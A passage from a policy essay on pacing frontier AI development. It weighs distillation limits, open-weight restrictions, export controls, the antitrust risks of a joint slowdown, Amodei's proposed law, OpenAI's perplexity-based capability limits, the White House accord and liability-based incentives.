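| Limits on distillation | Copiers, and sellers of access to models | Protects leaders' profit and slows followers | Works partly, since enforcement is weak abroad |
| Limits on open-weight models | Publishers, hosts and users in the country concerned | Protects leaders' profit | Works at home, but foreign weights stay available |
| Export controls | Sellers of chips and chip-making machines | Slows followers | Works, as long as enforcement holds |
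| Agreement among companies | Labs that sign | Slows leaders equally | Works until followers catch up |
| Amodei's proposed law | Companies at or near the frontier | Slows leaders equally | Works until followers catch up |
| OpenAI's ability limits | Labs that agree | Slows leaders equally | Works until followers catch up |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Builds checks, with little effect on speed | Unaffected |
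| Procurement and liability | Government suppliers, and firms that courts can reach | Rewards reliability over new abilities | Works in the home market |

### Limits on distillation

A lab can do little on its own to stop unauthorised distillation. It can close accounts or sue for breach of its terms of service, but neither does much against a shell company overseas. American copyright protects only works with a human author, so it is hard for a lab to claim rights in text its model wrote. Governments can do more. They could bar named firms from buying American chips or cloud services, or require everyone who sells access to strong models to check who their customers are.

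Labs could also share information about suspicious accounts, since someone banned by one lab for copying its models can move to another. Antitrust law hinders even this. According to Just Security, the law is so unclear that companies' lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at rival labs about security problems. Written guidance from the antitrust agencies would probably fix this.

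Broad limits on distillation would also restrict researchers and small developers who are doing nothing wrong, while a ban on fraud alone would still allow lawful distillation. Either would probably delay Chinese labs by only a few months, and Beijing has threatened to retaliate.

The limits ease the race only if the leaders use the extra months to slow down. Suppose the limits stretch an eight-month lead to eleven months. If the leaders then worked at half speed, followers at full speed would need 22 months to catch up, compared with 16 under the original lead. If the leaders keep going at full speed, the extra three months mostly increase the reward for building the next model.

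### Limits on open-weight models

Governments could bar domestic companies from publishing strong open-weight models or from using foreign ones. Either ban would make open-weight models less able to hold prices down, leaving that mainly to competition among closed labs.

Critics have accused Anthropic of wanting to restrict open-weight models. In the summer of 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict them. Google and OpenAI signed it, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier lab that had not. Axios described Anthropic as the only one of the three defending a business model they all depend on. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban. He called less capable open models "a public good", and said that stopping American companies from using Chinese ones would do little to hinder hostile governments or criminals. But he wanted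 tighter controls on advanced chips going to authoritarian governments.

Anthropic's proposals would burden open-weight models more than closed ones. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei asks for outside testing of every model trained with more than a set amount of computing. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Nobody can recall published weights, so an open-weight model would have to pass before its release.

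The effect of a testing requirement depends on its threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, a closed model, took eleven times as much computing to train as Kimi K2.5, one of the strongest open-weight models at its release. A computing threshold set between them would require testing for GPT-5 but not for Kimi K2.5. That would preserve cheap competition, but it would also exempt models that match the leaders' abilities with less computing. Basing the requirement on ability would close that gap but create more work for small labs.

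American limits on open-weight models would not reach a Chinese lab that publishes its weights at home. An American law could stop American hosts from serving the lab's model, and most companies would obey, but the people Amodei worries about would download it anyway. The limits would therefore do more to raise American labs' income than to reduce the danger, and they would do nothing to slow the leading labs.

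### Export controls

Export controls restrict the companies that sell advanced chips and the machines that make them, which limits what Chinese labs can buy. The controls are meant to slow those labs, so they don't need China's agreement. Mowshowitz names three bills that Amodei supports: the MATCH Act, which concerns chip-making equipment; the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress review chip sales to countries such as China; and the Chip Security Act, which would make it easier to find out where exported chips end up.

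Controls lower the followers' speed in the formula for catching up. If they cut it to five eighths of full speed, leaders at half speed with an eight-month lead would have 64 months before followers caught up (8 / (0.625 − 0.5)). If they cut it to half, followers would never catch up. Small changes in the followers' speed matter a lot when the two speeds are close, so a modest slowdown by the leaders combined with tight controls lasts much longer than either measure alone would suggest.

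Export controls on chips can also increase cheap competition in the short run, because a chip shortage gives a lab like Moonshot another reason to publish its weights. This effect is limited, since a lab needs chips to train a model before it can give it away. Controls also give a government that loses access to American chips a strong reason to pay for developing its own. That problem gets worse with time, so controls suit a slowdown of a few years better than a permanent one. Like limits on copying, controls raise the reward for leading, and they ease the race only if the leaders also agree to slow down.

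The American government has already used the same powers on an American lab, when it forced the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. Officials can evidently stop the sale of a frontier model without a new law, but they have no published standard for when they should.

### An agreement among companies

In the second step of the plan in Amodei's September essay, leading companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Parekh writes that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed the plan within hours, while Huang disagreed. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, soon confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

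Each member of such an agreement would be tempted to cheat, as the two-lab game implies. Amodei's first step is meant to address this by giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they can check what a lab is training. Antitrust law is the harder obstacle.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which means weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But courts treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the reasons for them, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause has the form of an agreement to limit output, since competitors promise each other to stop developing and releasing products.

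The legal risk depends on how the labs commit themselves. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the other labs, which stop work on similar models until someone has investigated and reduced the danger. If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little reason to expect that anyone will stop. A contract among all the labs carries the most risk. As a compromise, each lab could sign separately with one auditor who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, though one lab's failure would still halt another lab's product. A plaintiff would use the terms that make a pause hold, such as notification, inspection and penalties for leaving, to prove an illegal agreement.

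A safety argument may not protect labs from antitrust liability. Felstead describes a Supreme Court case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A judge might treat catastrophic risks from AI differently, but a lab would have to spend years in court to find out, and would risk triple damages.

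In one such case, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on September 18, alleging an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes the claimed harm as falling on paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and cites no internal documents. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. It uses Amodei's remark that some safety talks would need a narrow waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's later statement that OpenAI would not wait for one as evidence of intent. It does not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

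Labs have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption, but officials have shown little enthusiasm. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety rules and an antitrust exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Europe's top antitrust enforcer says competition reduces the risk from AI, though a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about joint safety work before judging it (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

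In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the most common answer from a panel of outside antitrust specialists was that labs need no antitrust exemption but would benefit from guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company in advance how it views a plan. One panellist warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A letter would reduce the risk of a federal case, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like the four in California.

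Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than calls for an antitrust waiver suggest. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* proposes that a professional body for AI researchers, comparable to the American Medical Association, could forbid its members from building unsafe AI. Because such a rule would not directly set prices or output, a court might apply the rule of reason to it. The paper says only that this argument is plausible, and an agreement on how fast labs may advance would go well beyond such a rule.

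Felstead thinks a law requiring labs to slow down would largely remove the antitrust problem, because labs that comply with it would not be conspiring. It would also let elected officials set the pace of development. Felstead saw no sign of such a law in June, but five months later Amodei published an outline of one.

### Amodei's five principles

The November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, undergo testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would let the government block training and internal use, extending the June essay's proposal to let it block releases.

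The other two principles deal with speed. One would set a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before anyone could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The other would block the training or deployment of models that cross capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match.

A waiting period before a lab may use a new model to develop the next one costs the lab little in sales, because it can sell the model while it waits. But the lab loses the head start that the stronger model would have given its research. The rule would have to cover customers too, or a rival could buy access on the first day and do the research that the maker may not do.

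In the AI Futures Project's model, a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland calls this helpful but too short. The estimate is also generous, because it applies the wait to every small improvement. Anthropic's voluntary wait is only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) interprets the difference as a sign of investor pressure. Amodei responds that the period may grow, and that even a short wait stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

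The thresholds would help old models' earnings more, because regulators could delay every leading lab's next model until its safeguards improved. Cheaper models from firms the law doesn't cover would still narrow the gap with all the leading labs' models.

Thresholds require someone to judge whether a model is safe enough, and researchers don't yet know how to do that reliably. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which inspectors could measure. Lifland still wants the government to have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

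The usual objection to an American law of this kind is that China would win. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. The leakage arithmetic supports this for a year or two of slower progress, but it supports a longer slowdown only if export controls keep Chinese labs from closing the gap.

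### OpenAI's limits and the dispute over a yardstick

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits would rise over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The plan would bind only labs that agreed to it, and it raises the antitrust problem because competitors would be agreeing on how good their products may be. In the two-lab game, the plan removes the gain from advancing alone as long as both labs are at the limit.

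Labs would need a common measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Researchers show the model real writing and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p(actual next token))

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and has no pass mark to dispute, and it tends to fall as labs pretrain larger models on more text.

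Anthropic responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to work on the idea, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to finish tasks, which doesn't necessarily make it better at predicting ordinary text. A lab that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning, and the rule would push labs to do so. Kaplan also thinks labs could easily game the measure, for instance by submitting a version that predicts text badly but works just as well.

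These objections are strong if perplexity is the only measure, but weaker if it is used alongside caps on research computing and tests of long tasks, because a lab would then have to cheat on all of them at once. Amodei gave OpenAI credit for the yardstick, so the two companies disagree more about what to measure than about whether to have a limit.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Its commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027.

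Those commitments don't require a lab to slow down, so they hardly change what it earns by holding back or building a stronger model. But they could help with verification. A lab will hold back only if it believes its rivals are doing so, and auditors who already know each company could confirm that. Amodei cites bank supervisors, who work alongside bank staff, as a precedent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. A company can dismiss or ignore a voluntary auditor.

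The accord also shows how much Washington will accept for now. The best argument for starting with promises is that making an existing audit a legal requirement is easier than creating one during an emergency.

### Paying for reliability

Governments could also make a model's mistakes cost its seller money. A lab could then earn more by making its current model reliable than by replacing it with a stronger one.

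Suppose a mistake does $50,000 of harm to someone other than the customer, and a cheap model makes such a mistake once in 10,000 jobs. The expected harm is $5 a job, compared with $1 for a more careful model that errs once in 50,000 jobs. If courts made sellers pay for the harm, the careful model's maker could charge $4 more per job than it can today without losing its advantage. Hosts of open-weight models would be liable in the same way wherever courts had jurisdiction over them, so cheap models that make costly mistakes would lose some of their price advantage.

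Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI law. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability alone would not fully align companies' incentives. A disaster could cost more than any lab owns, and a small host could go bankrupt. Amodei proposes combining liability with regulation, which would cover harms too large to repay. Karpf, citing former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan, adds that the commission could already hold AI companies liable more aggressively than it does.

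A government could contract to buy a fixed version of a model for several years, with standards for accuracy and support. The lab would then have a steady income from the model even after stronger models overtook it. But Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter, so a contract worth $1 billion a year would replace about 1.5% of it. Public buyers would have to spend far more, or banks and hospitals would have to adopt the same standards, before a large lab could afford to stop building stronger models.

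A policy that rewards reliability could also reward labs for building stronger models, since stronger models may be more reliable. It slows the race only to the extent that labs can reduce mistakes by testing and repairing the models they already have. Nobody knows how many mistakes labs can fix this way, but the work also makes models safer, so money spent on it would not be wasted.

### Does pacing protect incumbents?

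Many critics see the labs' proposals as a way to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his ambitions. He thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's share sale.

In August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others and produced a voluntary framework for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), in its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026), wants new guidance that protects useful cooperation, but not for firms with market power in highly concentrated industries. If regulators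 judged frontier AI to be such an industry, the guidance would not protect the companies that a pacing agreement needs. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in the outcome.

As critics argue, pacing can be profitable for the labs that take part. Testing can also burden small firms more than large ones. For example, a hypothetical $20 million testing programme would add about 3% to the cost of a $600 million model and 20% to the cost of a $100 million one.

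A speed limit on the leaders protects them only from one another. Firms below the threshold escape both the tests and the limit, and they gain on the leaders every month. Limits on copying, open-weight models and chips would protect the leaders from these followers. Anthropic supports export controls and action against unauthorised distillation as well as the speed limit, a combination that would protect it from both other leaders and followers. Leakage makes the combination hard to avoid, because the measures that hold followers back also make a slowdown last.

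Who sets the pace therefore matters as much as how slow it is. A private agreement would let the leading labs decide how long their own products stay ahead. Under a statute, a public agency would decide, and would have to answer to courts and to the firms it left out. Embedded evaluators raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects that evaluators earning a fifth of that would end up applying for them, while evaluators paid by the company's backers could hardly be independent.

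The evaluators have spoken publicly so far. In November METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic had given access a month earlier, published findings that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Amodei's proposed law would require such evaluators, which answers part of Karpf's objection. The law would still have to settle who hires them and who pays.
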